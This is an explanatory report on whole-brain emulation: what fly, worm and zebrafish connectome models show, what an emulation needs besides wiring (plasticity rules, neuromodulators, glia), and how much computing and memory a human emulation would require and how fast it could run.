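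That account describes a combination of existing models. The brain is the one by Shiu, who now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, an academic simulation with 87 joints and realistic physics. Every 15 milliseconds the two exchange information:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
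2. The brain model runs, and activity spreads through the connectome.
3. The software reads a handful of output neurons. Two steer, one sets the forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
4. Controllers in the body turn these signals into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The walking controller had already learned to imitate real flies' steps. According to the critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, about 15,000 neurons in a living fly's nerve cord translate the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon's model contains none of them. The connectome therefore influenced when the fly walked, turned, groomed or ate, but not how its legs moved in any of these behaviours. The visual activity shown in Eon's video, which the company calls somewhat "decorative", had little influence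 on what the fly did.

Even the choice of behaviour is weak evidence about the connectome. The critique points out that a short script could produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that supports research on brain emulation, argues that the body model can turn even a noisy, badly timed signal into a normal-looking step. Viewers can't tell from the video whether the brain model is accurate.

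Eon concedes most of this and says the work does not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). By the field's definitions, it is a simple brain model attached to a separately built body. It does show that researchers can run the two together in a continuous loop, which is useful for later tests.

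### Does the wiring matter once a model has a body?

Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington replied to Eon with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to the body of a fly, using an artificial neural network to translate between them. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for producing the desired result. The fly walked, but worms have no legs and their connectome can't contain a plan for walking, so the trained network must have supplied most of the coordination.

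The journal's reviewers agreed that this was a fair warning, but asked for stricter controls. The team had not tested whether a randomly connected network would do equally well. One reviewer also noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the trained network might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The sphinx also does not exactly reproduce Eon's method. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon's account describes hand-chosen links and walking controllers trained by imitation.

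A fairer test scrambles the wiring and keeps everything else the same. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran this test on a trained controller called FlyGM. They kept the fly's connections fixed but trained the inputs, the outputs and a set of properties for each neuron. On the hardest turning task, the model's heading was off by an average of 8.3 degrees. A scrambled version, in which each neuron had the same number of connections but different partners, was off by 13.6 degrees, and an ordinary neural network was off by 13.9.

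The real wiring helped, but the model with scrambled wiring could still walk. Training can also hide biological mistakes. FlyGM treats the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, although it is often inhibitory in flies and about a quarter of their neurons use it. When Shiu and colleagues tested the same assumption in their untrained model, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1 to 16 percent. FlyGM learned to walk despite this assumption, so its success is weak evidence that its internal activity resembles a fly's.

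*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built without training. The team used a newer connectome that includes the nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons in all, and kept every parameter from the 2024 brain model. They first tested 15 pathways with known functions, using criteria written in advance. Seven passed, including those for sugar, bitter taste and part of the escape response. The pathways that worked generally supplied at least 2 percent of their target neuron's input. One pathway failed because the neuron that triggers a fly's emergency take-off drives its muscles partly through gap junctions, which are electrical connections that the connectome lacks. When the team added one by hand, the signal passed.

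They then put the network in a body and released it in arenas containing sources of odour. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of the sources, while a fly with scrambled wiring reached 18 percent. Both results depend on a rule the researchers wrote, which compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates a turn. The connectome supplies only one number to this rule, representing how attractive the odour is. When the team removed the mushroom body, the brain region that produces this number, the fly found no sources. When they replaced the number with a constant, it found all of them. The experiment therefore shows that the real wiring produces a signal for "approach" and the scrambled wiring mostly doesn't, but not that the connectome can navigate.

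The model also responded wrongly to smells. A real odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the mushroom body's main neurons, which helps the fly tell one smell from another. In the model, 68 percent responded to either of two odours, and nearly as many kept firing after the odour was gone. Minnick and colleagues could bring the activity into the normal range only by reducing the strength of one class of synapse to about 15 percent of its original value. In living flies, the cells that form these synapses excite their neighbours largely through electrical contacts, so counting their chemical synapses gives a wrong estimate of their effect.

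### Larval zebrafish: activity and wiring from one animal

Researchers have recorded almost every neuron in a larval zebrafish and then imaged the same fish's brain to map its wiring, which they have not yet done for the worm or the fly. Google Research and its collaborators recorded the fish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and other visual stimuli, then preserved its brain and imaged it with an electron microscope. By aligning the two sets of images, they can match a neuron's activity with its connections. In other species, modellers usually have to combine wiring from one animal with activity from others, so when a model's predictions don't match the recorded activity, they can't tell whether the cause is the model or differences between individuals.

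The activity recording is the basis of the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (ZAPBench), which Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues introduced in 2025. The recording samples more than 70,000 neurons roughly once per second. A model receives a stretch of past activity and must predict every neuron's activity over the next 32 steps, about half a minute. The model's score is its average error. The benchmark reserves one type of stimulus for testing, so that a model can't succeed just by memorising the fish's responses to the others.

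The first entrants, which included time-series and video models, beat simple guesses such as repeating the average, but left much room for improvement. None of them used the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the first standardised benchmarks as a sign that the field is maturing. Modellers will eventually be able to run the same test on models with and without the connectome. If adding the wiring reduces the error, especially for unfamiliar stimuli, then it provides information that past activity alone did not. The fully proofread map was still unfinished in September 2026, so modellers had yet to make this comparison.

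A video-prediction network might forecast the fish's activity accurately without representing any synapses, so a high score would not by itself make a model an emulation. One measurement per second is also far too slow to show individual spikes.

### Why the same wiring can behave in different ways

A problem for all these models is that many combinations of unknown properties are compatible with one wiring diagram. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, and B fires ten times a second whenever A is active. The synapses between them could be strong and B hard to excite, or the synapses weak and B easy to excite. A recording of this one situation can't distinguish the two possibilities, but B would respond differently in each case if a third neuron also excited it.

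The problem gets worse in networks with loops, where each neuron's activity eventually affects its own input. In 2004 Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls a crustacean's stomach. Many versions with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced almost the same rhythm. Researchers who study flies expected similar trouble. A few years before the whole fly brain was mapped, Scheffer and Meinertzhagen asked in *A connectome is not enough* what they would need besides the wiring diagram.

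In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied how much a connectome narrows down a network's possible activity. They built an artificial "teacher" network to stand for the real brain, and trained a "student" with exactly the same connections to copy its behaviour. They did not give the student the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. The student often learned to produce the right output while its internal activity remained quite different from the teacher's. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons usually matched too.

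This result is encouraging for emulating large brains, because it may not be necessary to record the whole brain. But the student model had exactly the right connection strengths, and its equations had the same form as the teacher's. The worm experiments suggest that real connectomes omit whole channels of communication, and adjusting the properties of the listed neurons cannot fully replace a missing channel.

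Knowledge of cell types also narrows the possibilities. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with tens of thousands of neurons of 64 types. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers. They then adjusted these numbers until the network could detect motion in videos. The training used no recordings of neural activity, yet the model predicted the responses that dozens of earlier experiments had found. The method works well here because the circuit repeats the same pattern across the eye and biologists know its function. It would be harder to apply to a whole brain, which has no single task to train on.

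Targeted stimulation provides the most direct evidence. By switching on a neuron when it would normally be silent, experimenters can separate its effect from those of the neurons that usually fire with it. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that, for this reason, passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and they describe proposals to systematically stimulate every neuron in small animals such as the worm. Modellers can also use the results to test their models. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) stimulates the simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map comparable with the one from living worms.

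### The argument from the worm

Sceptics often argue that if scientists can't faithfully model the worm's 300 neurons after having its complete wiring diagram for forty years, they have little hope of emulating the 86 billion in a human brain.

Schons replies that the worm's simplicity is misleading. Modellers had enough computing power, since computers from the 1980s could already run a few thousand simple neurons, but they lacked activity data. A wriggling worm is in some ways harder to record than a larger animal that keeps still. The Asterisk essay makes a similar case from the history of recording tools. Bright, sensitive sensors for neural activity and microscopes fast enough to scan a whole worm brain became available only around 2013 to 2015, after the first wave of simulation projects had stalled. The essay's author, who works on such a model, thinks the task is now possible with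 data from thousands of worms.

The lack of measured parameters explains the failures of past models fairly well. But if models need those measurements, a wiring diagram is not enough, and this matters more for humans than for worms. Researchers can hope to record and stimulate every neuron in a worm, but no known method could do the same in a person. A human emulation would therefore need general rules for inferring how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, and scientists would have to learn those rules in smaller animals first.

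The failure to model the worm is therefore better evidence that human emulation won't come soon than that it is impossible. That evidence will become stronger if researchers collect large sets of stimulation data over the next several years and the models still fail. A good worm model would remove the sceptics' favourite example, but it wouldn't show that the same rules hold for human neurons.

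## What must an emulation contain besides the wiring?

Besides the wiring, an emulation needs rules for how its neurons respond to signals and how its synapses change. The rules for the slowest changes are the least understood. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether a model can leave out hormones, glial cells and most of the chemistry inside neurons.

### Why a frozen emulation forgets

An emulation whose synapse strengths are fixed can still hold information briefly, because activity in a network can continue after its cause has gone. If someone told it a phone number, some of its neurons might keep firing, so it could use the number in a reply. It would lose the number once other activity replaced that pattern. In a living brain, the conversation would also have changed the strengths of some synapses, and those changes could later revive the pattern.

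Some people with damage to the hippocampus, a region needed to form new memories of events, live in a similar condition. They can converse and recall their distant past, but they forget a conversation minutes after it ends. They can still learn new physical skills, while a fully frozen emulation could not do even that.

If an emulation's synapses were fixed, its behaviour might also deteriorate over longer periods. Neurons that lose much of their input often grow new synapses, while overactive ones tend to lose them (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Rewiring of adult neural networks*). These changes help keep activity within a normal range. Without them, even a small error in the emulation's synapses could leave it permanently too quiet or too active.

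### Spikes and short-term changes

Neurons respond to their inputs within milliseconds. Modellers have had good equations for these responses since 1952, when Hodgkin and Huxley described how ion channels in a squid's axon open and close as the voltage changes. The main uncertainty is how much of a neuron's shape to include. Some compartment models divide a cell into thousands of parts, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that two to five are enough in many situations. Modellers would also have to find the right parameter values for each cell.

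Synapses also change temporarily with use, over tens of milliseconds to seconds. In the standard description, the Tsodyks–Markram model, each synapse has a limited supply of transmitter that runs down with each spike and then recovers. Suppose a synapse starts with 100 units and each spike releases half of what is left. Three spikes in quick succession would release 50, 25 and 12.5 units, so the third would have a quarter of the effect of the first. Other synapses grow stronger over a burst of spikes.

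Zanichelli and colleagues say this simple model of short-term synaptic changes fits experiments well, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that such changes require only one to three extra variables per synapse. An emulation could therefore include them even if the long-term strengths of its synapses were fixed. But that emulation couldn't form lasting memories, because short-term changes fade within seconds.

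### A rule for learning

Long-term strengthening and weakening begin within minutes and can last for hours or days. The best-known rule for them is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which the order of two neurons' spikes determines whether the synapse between them gets stronger or weaker. Sjöström and Gerstner (2010), in *Spike-timing dependent plasticity*, give a common version:

Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

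Δw = −A₋ × e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, and Δt is the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's spike. A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change. The time constants τ₊ and τ₋, each about 10 milliseconds, set how quickly the effect shrinks as the time between the spikes grows.

For example, suppose A₊ and A₋ are both 1 percent of the synapse's original strength. If the receiving neuron fires 5 milliseconds after the sending neuron, the synapse gains 1% × e^(−0.5), or about 0.61 percent. Sixty such pairings, a typical number in an experiment, would strengthen it by about 36 percent. Sixty pairings with a 20-millisecond gap would add only about 8 percent. If the receiving neuron fired 5 milliseconds before the sending neuron instead, sixty pairings would weaken the synapse by about 36 percent.

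The formula fails when neurons fire quickly. Suppose the receiving neuron always fires 10 milliseconds after the sending one, and the pair repeats 50 times a second. Each new spike from the sender then also arrives 10 milliseconds after the receiver's previous spike, so the formula's gains and losses cancel. In experiments, however, rapid pairing strengthens synapses more than slow pairing. Modellers can reproduce this result with a rule in which strengthening depends on three spikes, one from the sender and two from the receiver. Both rules summarise experimental results without representing the molecules that change the synapse, so they may not hold in untested conditions.

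### Why a rule from a dish may fail in a brain

Researchers worked out most of these rules in brain slices or cultured neurons, where they control the surrounding fluid. The fluid's calcium level affects how much calcium flows into the receiving cell. A large flow usually strengthens the synapse, while a smaller one weakens it or does nothing. *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Inglebert and Debanne, 2021) notes that most experiments have used 2 to 3 millimolar calcium, while the fluid in a young rodent's brain contains about 1.3 to 1.8.

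Inglebert, Aljadeff and colleagues (2020) tested the standard pairing of single spikes at different calcium levels in slices of hippocampus:

| Calcium | Sending neuron fires first | Receiving neuron fires first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 millimolar | Synapse strengthens | Synapse weakens |
| 1.8 millimolar | Synapse weakens | Synapse weakens |
| 1.3 millimolar | No change | No change |

The classic pattern returned at natural calcium levels when the receiving neuron fired three or four spikes instead of one, or when spikes were paired at least five times a second instead of about once every three seconds. Synapses in a living brain may therefore follow a similar rule but ignore isolated pairs of spikes. An emulation that used the 3-millimolar rule would change its synapses whenever two spikes fell close together. Since neurons fire constantly, these unwanted changes could gradually overwrite its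 memories.

Much less is known about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* (2022) found no published experiments on this question in the neocortex. Its simulations suggest that at 1.2 millimolar calcium, synapses between one type of cortical neuron strengthen only when the pairing repeats at least 30 times a second. Calcium is only one of the differences between a dish and a brain. According to *A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity with geometrical readout* (2023), the results also depend on temperature and the animal's age, and the best-known measurements of spike-timing-dependent plasticity came from cultured neurons at room temperature.

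A slice also lacks most of the neuromodulators that a living brain supplies. At one hippocampal synapse, activating a type of dopamine receptor turns weakening into strengthening. When researchers replayed natural activity patterns in a slice, the synapses strengthened only in the presence of a drug that mimics acetylcholine, another neuromodulator.

Tests of the rules in living animals have found weaker and less consistent effects. In one experiment on adult rats, pairing whisker movements with spikes often weakened the response for only five to ten minutes, and rarely strengthened it. Most such experiments use anaesthetised animals, whose neuromodulators are probably far from normal levels, so they don't establish what happens in awake, learning animals.

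### How synapses grow and disappear

A brain also gains and loses synapses over days and weeks. Fauth and colleagues report that nobody can yet predict exactly where or when this will happen. Large synapses and old ones are more likely to survive, and new ones often appear near synapses that learning has recently strengthened. Blocking neural activity for more than eight hours caused neurons to grow new dendritic spines in some experiments, but prolonged inhibition removed spines in others.

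Some synapses form and disappear even when researchers block all activity, so modellers treat the process as partly random. If the randomness is real, an emulation would need only the right probabilities of synapses forming and disappearing. But some of the apparent randomness may have unidentified causes, and a model that left them out could lose the wrong synapses.

Where dendritic spines grow seems to matter for some memories. *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction* (2026) reports that mice lose spines in part of the frontal cortex when they learn to fear a signal. When they later learn that the signal is harmless, new spines grow very close to where the lost ones were. A model that matched only the average rate of spine growth would not reproduce this pattern.

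### Measuring the rules

To find out how learning changes a synapse, researchers would ideally measure the same synapse in full detail before and after training. The methods that show this detail kill the tissue, so each sample records a single moment. Comparing trained animals with untrained ones helps, but the two groups' brains also differ for other reasons.

Microscopes can follow some synapses in living animals. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) tracked inhibitory synapses on one class of neuron in the mouse hippocampus for two weeks. Fauth and colleagues point out that these methods cover only part of a network. They usually show the receiving neuron without the neurons that signal to it, or the positions of synapses without the neurons they connect.

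Another approach is to grow large numbers of human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in controlled ways and chemically fix them at different times afterwards. Each neuron would still provide only one measurement, but thousands of similar neurons could show how the change unfolds. Each measurement might cost roughly $30 to $100. Including equipment, a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, which is more than the lowest estimate for imaging a human brain.

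Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rule regardless of its surroundings, but the dopamine experiments suggest that context matters, which would raise the number. Neurons also take one to three months to mature in culture, which limits how much extra money could speed up the work. The rules are probably similar enough between people that researchers would need to make most of the measurements only once for the whole field. They would also have to reproduce natural conditions in the dish, or they would measure the wrong rule.

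Researchers could instead simulate the molecules in a synapse. They would need fewer runs because the simulation would show every molecule throughout the process, but each simulated measurement would cost roughly $20,000 to $2 million with current methods.

### Neuromodulators, glia and the body

Neuromodulators have the strongest case for inclusion among the components that most brain models omit. They affect mood, perception and learning, and the worm experiments showed that signals can travel through neuropeptides where the wiring predicts no response. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008 and thought an emulation would probably need to include all their interactions. Sensors for living brains detect only a small fraction of these chemicals. Simulating neuromodulators may be fairly easy, since many spread widely and a program could track their average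 concentration in small regions. Measuring how each type of neuron responds to each chemical is the hard part.

Gap junctions clearly matter in some circuits, such as the one for the fly's emergency take-off. They are only about 2 nanometres wide, so connectomes often miss them. They also change with activity, and Fauth and colleagues say the junctions' effect on whole networks is still unclear.

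The evidence on glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, is harder to interpret. Glia called astrocytes release substances that help synapses form, while microglia help remove synapses. Glia can also excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation would need at least ten times as much storage if these effects depend on fine detail. But glial signals usually take seconds or longer, so a model could update them much less often than spikes. It might also include some of the effects of glia in its rules for synapses, without representing each glial cell.

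Hormones raise the question of how much of the body an emulation must include. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the view that a person's temperament and drives depend on their body's particular chemistry, so a faithful emulation would have to reproduce it. The opposing view is that hormones mostly cause temporary changes, while memories and lasting traits are stored in the brain. People can lose limbs and have organs replaced without losing their identity, which supports the second view but doesn't show that a brain would work normally without hormones. Sandberg and Bostrom think a model of the body's chemistry would be relatively simple, because it involves only 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change slowly.

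The chemistry inside neurons may matter less for reading a brain's current state than for predicting how it will change. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study of mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. If this holds throughout the human brain, a scan could reveal how strong each synapse is without recording every molecule. But two synapses of the same size might respond differently to the next hour's activity, because lasting changes require the cell to make new proteins, and cells differ in the molecules that control protein production.

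### What drugs, sleep loss and genes show

Small chemical changes can alter learning and mood while leaving the wiring almost intact, at least at first. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories, but people who take a moderate dose can still talk and recall their past. Antidepressants that act on serotonin change how people process emotions. Sleep loss disrupts the process that makes new memories last, partly by affecting protein production.

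Some studies have also linked differences in thinking to a common genetic variant that changes one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. The variant's effect is small at most, so it is weaker evidence than the drugs. In animals, researchers can disrupt plasticity more directly with drugs or genetic changes, and *Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines* (2026) notes that this impairs behaviour that relies on memory.

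Two emulations with identical wiring could learn at different rates or have different moods if the rules for their simulated chemistry differed slightly. But people tolerate a good deal of chemical variation. Someone who takes an antidepressant or misses a night's sleep usually still seems like the same person to their friends.

### How much error could an emulation tolerate?

Supporters of a coarse model point out that real brains survive much larger disturbances. Some people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. Sandberg and Bostrom add that people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped. They expect scanning to lose the brain's ongoing activity, and therefore probably its most recent memories, but not the person's identity. If a brain can restart from its structure alone, an emulation may not need to capture every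 passing chemical state.

The opposing argument is that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would gradually become a different person, much as someone might on a drug they could never stop taking. Larger errors could leave it confused or psychotic, or push its activity into patterns that no living brain could produce.

The brain's ability to recover from injury is only weak evidence that an emulation could tolerate errors in its learning rules. An injury destroys some neurons, but the survivors still follow the right rules and can adapt. An error in a learning rule would affect every synapse governed by that rule for as long as the emulation ran. An error that made synapses 0.1 percent stronger each day would make them 44 percent stronger after a year. An emulation with accurate rules for regulating its own activity might correct this drift, but those rules are among the least understood.

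How much detail an emulation needs depends on how long it must run and what it is for. A coarse model might reproduce a few seconds of perception or speech well enough to study. It is much less likely to preserve someone's personality through a year of new experiences, and performing well in a short test would not show that it could.

Zanichelli and colleagues want to find out which details matter by collecting complete data on small animals first. Modellers could then remove glia or a neuromodulator from a working model and see whether its predictions get worse. These tests could identify some unnecessary details, but results from a worm or a fish can't show whether a human emulation's mood and judgement would remain normal for years.

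## How much computing would a human emulation need, and how fast could it run?

If fairly simple neuron models and fixed synapses are enough, running a human emulation at the speed of a living brain would take about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per second and roughly 3 petabytes (3 million gigabytes) of fast memory. The largest AI data centres already have hardware on about this scale. But nobody knows whether such simple models are enough. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that an emulation would need between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much biological detail it must include to be faithful.

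### Counting the operations

A computer runs a brain model in short time steps, and at each step it calculates the new state of every neuron and synapse. The usual step is 0.1 milliseconds, so one second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps. The cost per second is therefore:

number of units × 10,000 steps × operations per update

Zanichelli and colleagues consider two versions of a human model. The simpler one has point neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more detailed one has five-compartment neurons that follow Hodgkin and Huxley's ion-channel equations, and synapses that weaken with use and then recover. The table assumes 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. One exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second.

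| | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per neuron per step | Up to 4 | 345 |
| All neurons | 0.003 exaFLOP/s | 0.3 exaFLOP/s |
| Operations per synapse per step | About 6 | 8 |
| All synapses | About 10 exaFLOP/s | 13.6 exaFLOP/s |
| Total | About 10 exaFLOP/s | About 14 exaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 1–3 petabytes | 2.7 petabytes |

(The six operations per synapse in the simpler model are worked backwards from its published total.)

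Synapses account for most of the computation because there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron. Replacing point neurons with five-compartment ones multiplies the computation per neuron by at least 86 but raises the total by only about 40 percent, and most of that increase comes from the more complicated synapses. But at about 69 operations per compartment, neurons with 230 compartments each would need as much computation as all the synapses.

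Both versions leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term plasticity, so they describe a frozen-weights emulation. The memo on the AI transition estimates that long-term plasticity would roughly double both the arithmetic and the memory, because each synapse would need a record of its recent activity. The totals also exclude fitting the model to measurements, for which Zanichelli and colleagues could find no reliable general estimate.

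### Converting the totals to chips

The memo measures hardware in Nvidia H100s, AI chips from 2022 that each have 80 gigabytes of memory and can do about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. Dividing each model's total operations per second by that speed gives about 150,000 chips for the simpler model and about 209,000 for the detailed one.

AI companies quote much higher speeds for the same chip. Those figures come from special circuits that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, which is most of what a language model does. A brain model can't use these circuits well, because each neuron connects to a tiny, irregular fraction of the others. Zanichelli and colleagues consider human emulation feasible on Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, and cite a theoretical speed of over 100 exaFLOP/s. Without the special circuits, the same cluster would manage about 7 exaFLOP/s,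 or 13 with less precise 16-bit numbers. That is slightly too little for the detailed model, even if every chip ran at full speed.

### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

Chips spend most of a brain simulation waiting for data. In the detailed model, each synapse takes up about 16 bytes. A program that updates every synapse at every step must read all of them 10,000 times per second:

170 trillion synapses × 16 bytes × 10,000 ≈ 27 exabytes per second

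An H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second from its memory, so this would take nine million chips, over 40 times as many as the arithmetic requires. Processing speed has been outpacing data-transfer speed for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown 3-fold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory speed and 1.4-fold for the speed of links between chips.

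An event-driven program avoids most of this traffic. Between spikes, a synapse's state fades along a known curve, so the program can ignore the synapse until the next spike arrives and then calculate the whole change at once. The memo estimates that this takes about 100 operations per spike. If neurons fire once per second on average, each synapse needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000. The program must still update the neurons' own equations at every step, so the total arithmetic falls only about 44-fold in theory. The memo estimates a 10- to 50-fold reduction in practice, but published tests of the method cover only networks that fit on one chip.

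Event-driven programs still have to store every synapse, so memory capacity becomes the limit. Storing three petabytes on 80-gigabyte chips would take 37,500 chips, near the top of the memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000. At the memo's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $75,000 an hour. The 20,000 chips in its central estimate would hold only 1.6 petabytes. The memo's own memory estimate with plasticity included is 3.5 petabytes, and its lower chip counts depend on deleting the weakest synapses, possibly half of them or more.

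Nobody has tested such deletion in a detailed brain model. It would be especially risky in a personal emulation because it might erase memories. Around 40,000 H100s is therefore a safer estimate than 20,000 for an emulation that keeps all its synapses. Schons also estimates 20,000 chips for a human and 20 for a mouse, but he assumes the simplest possible neurons.

Newer chips reduce the number needed. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 10,400 of them could hold 3 petabytes. The supercomputer El Capitan already has 5.4 petabytes of suitable memory. Getting enough memory therefore depends on money and priorities. The harder engineering problem is making thousands of chips work together.

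When a neuron on one chip fires, the program has to send the spike to every other chip that holds one of its targets. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, call this exchange of spikes the main bottleneck in large networks of point neurons. In *Digital Twin Brain*, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reports measuring the effect with 15 billion simulated neurons on 1,000 GPUs (the type of chip used for AI, including the H100). With the same number of neurons and synapses, the model ran much faster when each small block of brain connected only to two neighbouring blocks than when the connections followed a human brain scan.

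### The largest runs so far

To test hardware and software, researchers have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. None of these simulations is an emulation, because none uses wiring measured synapse by synapse.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | Basis of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 | Macaque brain data |
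| Cortex model on Japan's K computer | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | 322 | Distance between neurons |
| Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65–119 | MRI of one person |
| Mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 | Atlas of mouse connections |
| Macaque visual areas, NEST GPU | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 15 | Macaque brain data |

The Fudan run, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), comes closest to human size. It used 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times per second and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times per second. The commonly quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is therefore the slowest of the reported results.

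To run the model at all, the team used time steps of 1 millisecond, ten times longer than in the estimates above. They also cut the average number of incoming synapses per neuron to 1,000 in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum. The cerebellum has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, so the cut there saved a lot of memory. The model also leaves out learning and the delay between a spike and its arrival.

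Lu and colleagues couldn't measure the strengths of trillions of synapses, so they adjusted a smaller model of 200 million neurons until its simulated blood-flow signals matched an author's brain scans. They then drew the large model's synapse strengths from the same statistical distributions. With the author at rest, the fitted signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. In a test where he rated pictures, they fitted the activity of one visual region to his scans and let it spread through the model. The average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53. Because the scans are so coarse, even a perfect match would be weak evidence about individual neurons.

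The mouse cortex simulation has far fewer neurons but models each in much more detail. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle told GeekWire that every neuron has hundreds of compartments. The team used all 158,976 nodes of Fugaku, which has a speed of 0.442 exaFLOP/s. Running the model in real time would take a computer 32 times faster, at about 14 exaFLOP/s, which equals the estimate for an entire human brain with five-compartment neurons. The comparison is rough because software never reaches a machine's full speed, but it shows how much the human estimates depend on assuming few compartments per neuron.

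The mouse model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but he adds that running a brain model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

A European group that includes Germany's Jülich Research Centre is preparing to simulate a network at the scale of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on the supercomputer JUPITER. Golosio and colleagues predicted from smaller tests that such a network could run there, although Futurism reported that the group had "demonstrated" it. Their largest actual run had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs, about 1 percent of the planned number of neurons. To check that larger networks would fit in memory, they had four processes each build the share they would hold of such a network, without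 running it.

These test networks were wired at random, and the software generates the connections as it builds the network. Golosio and colleagues leave two features for future work. One is loading a complete connectome efficiently from a file. The other is creating and removing synapses during a run on many GPUs, which an emulation would need to learn as a brain does.

### What limits the speed

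In the standard method, every chip must finish each 0.1-millisecond step before any of them starts the following one, because a spike on one chip may change what a neuron on another does next. The slowest chip therefore limits the speed of the whole emulation. To run at N times real time, the chips must finish all the calculation and communication in a step within 100/N microseconds.

The memo uses this budget to set a ceiling of about five times real time:

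1. If 20,000 chips share the brain, each holds about 4.3 million neurons.
2. At 345 operations per neuron, each chip must do about 1.5 billion operations per step.
3. An H100 using 16-bit numbers does about 130 trillion operations per second, so this takes 11 microseconds.
4. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times real time, it lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neurons.

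This ceiling is probably too high, because the calculation leaves out the time to fetch synapses from memory. Each of the 20,000 chips would hold 8.5 billion synapses. If neurons fire once per second, about 850,000 of these receive a spike in each step. The memo allows 64 bytes of memory traffic for each, or 54 megabytes in total, which would take 18 microseconds at the chip's full memory speed. But according to the memo, such scattered reads reach only 10 to 30 percent of full speed, so they would take 60 to 180 microseconds. The emulation would then run at between about 0.5 and 1.7 times real time. Deleting half the synapses would double those speeds, while a higher firing rate would reduce them.

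More chips would help up to a point. With 200,000 chips, each would hold a tenth as many neurons and synapses and finish its work ten times faster. But a message would still take about a microsecond to travel from one chip to another and back. At 100 times real time, each step lasts only one microsecond, so no number of chips could keep up if they had to synchronise at every step.

Signal delays in the brain offer a way to relax that limit. Spikes often take a millisecond or more to travel between distant regions, so the chips simulating those regions could exchange spikes in batches, every ten steps or so. This would let a program tolerate slower links, but it would have to place neighbouring neurons on the same chip. Golosio and colleagues say their software still leaves this kind of arrangement to the user.

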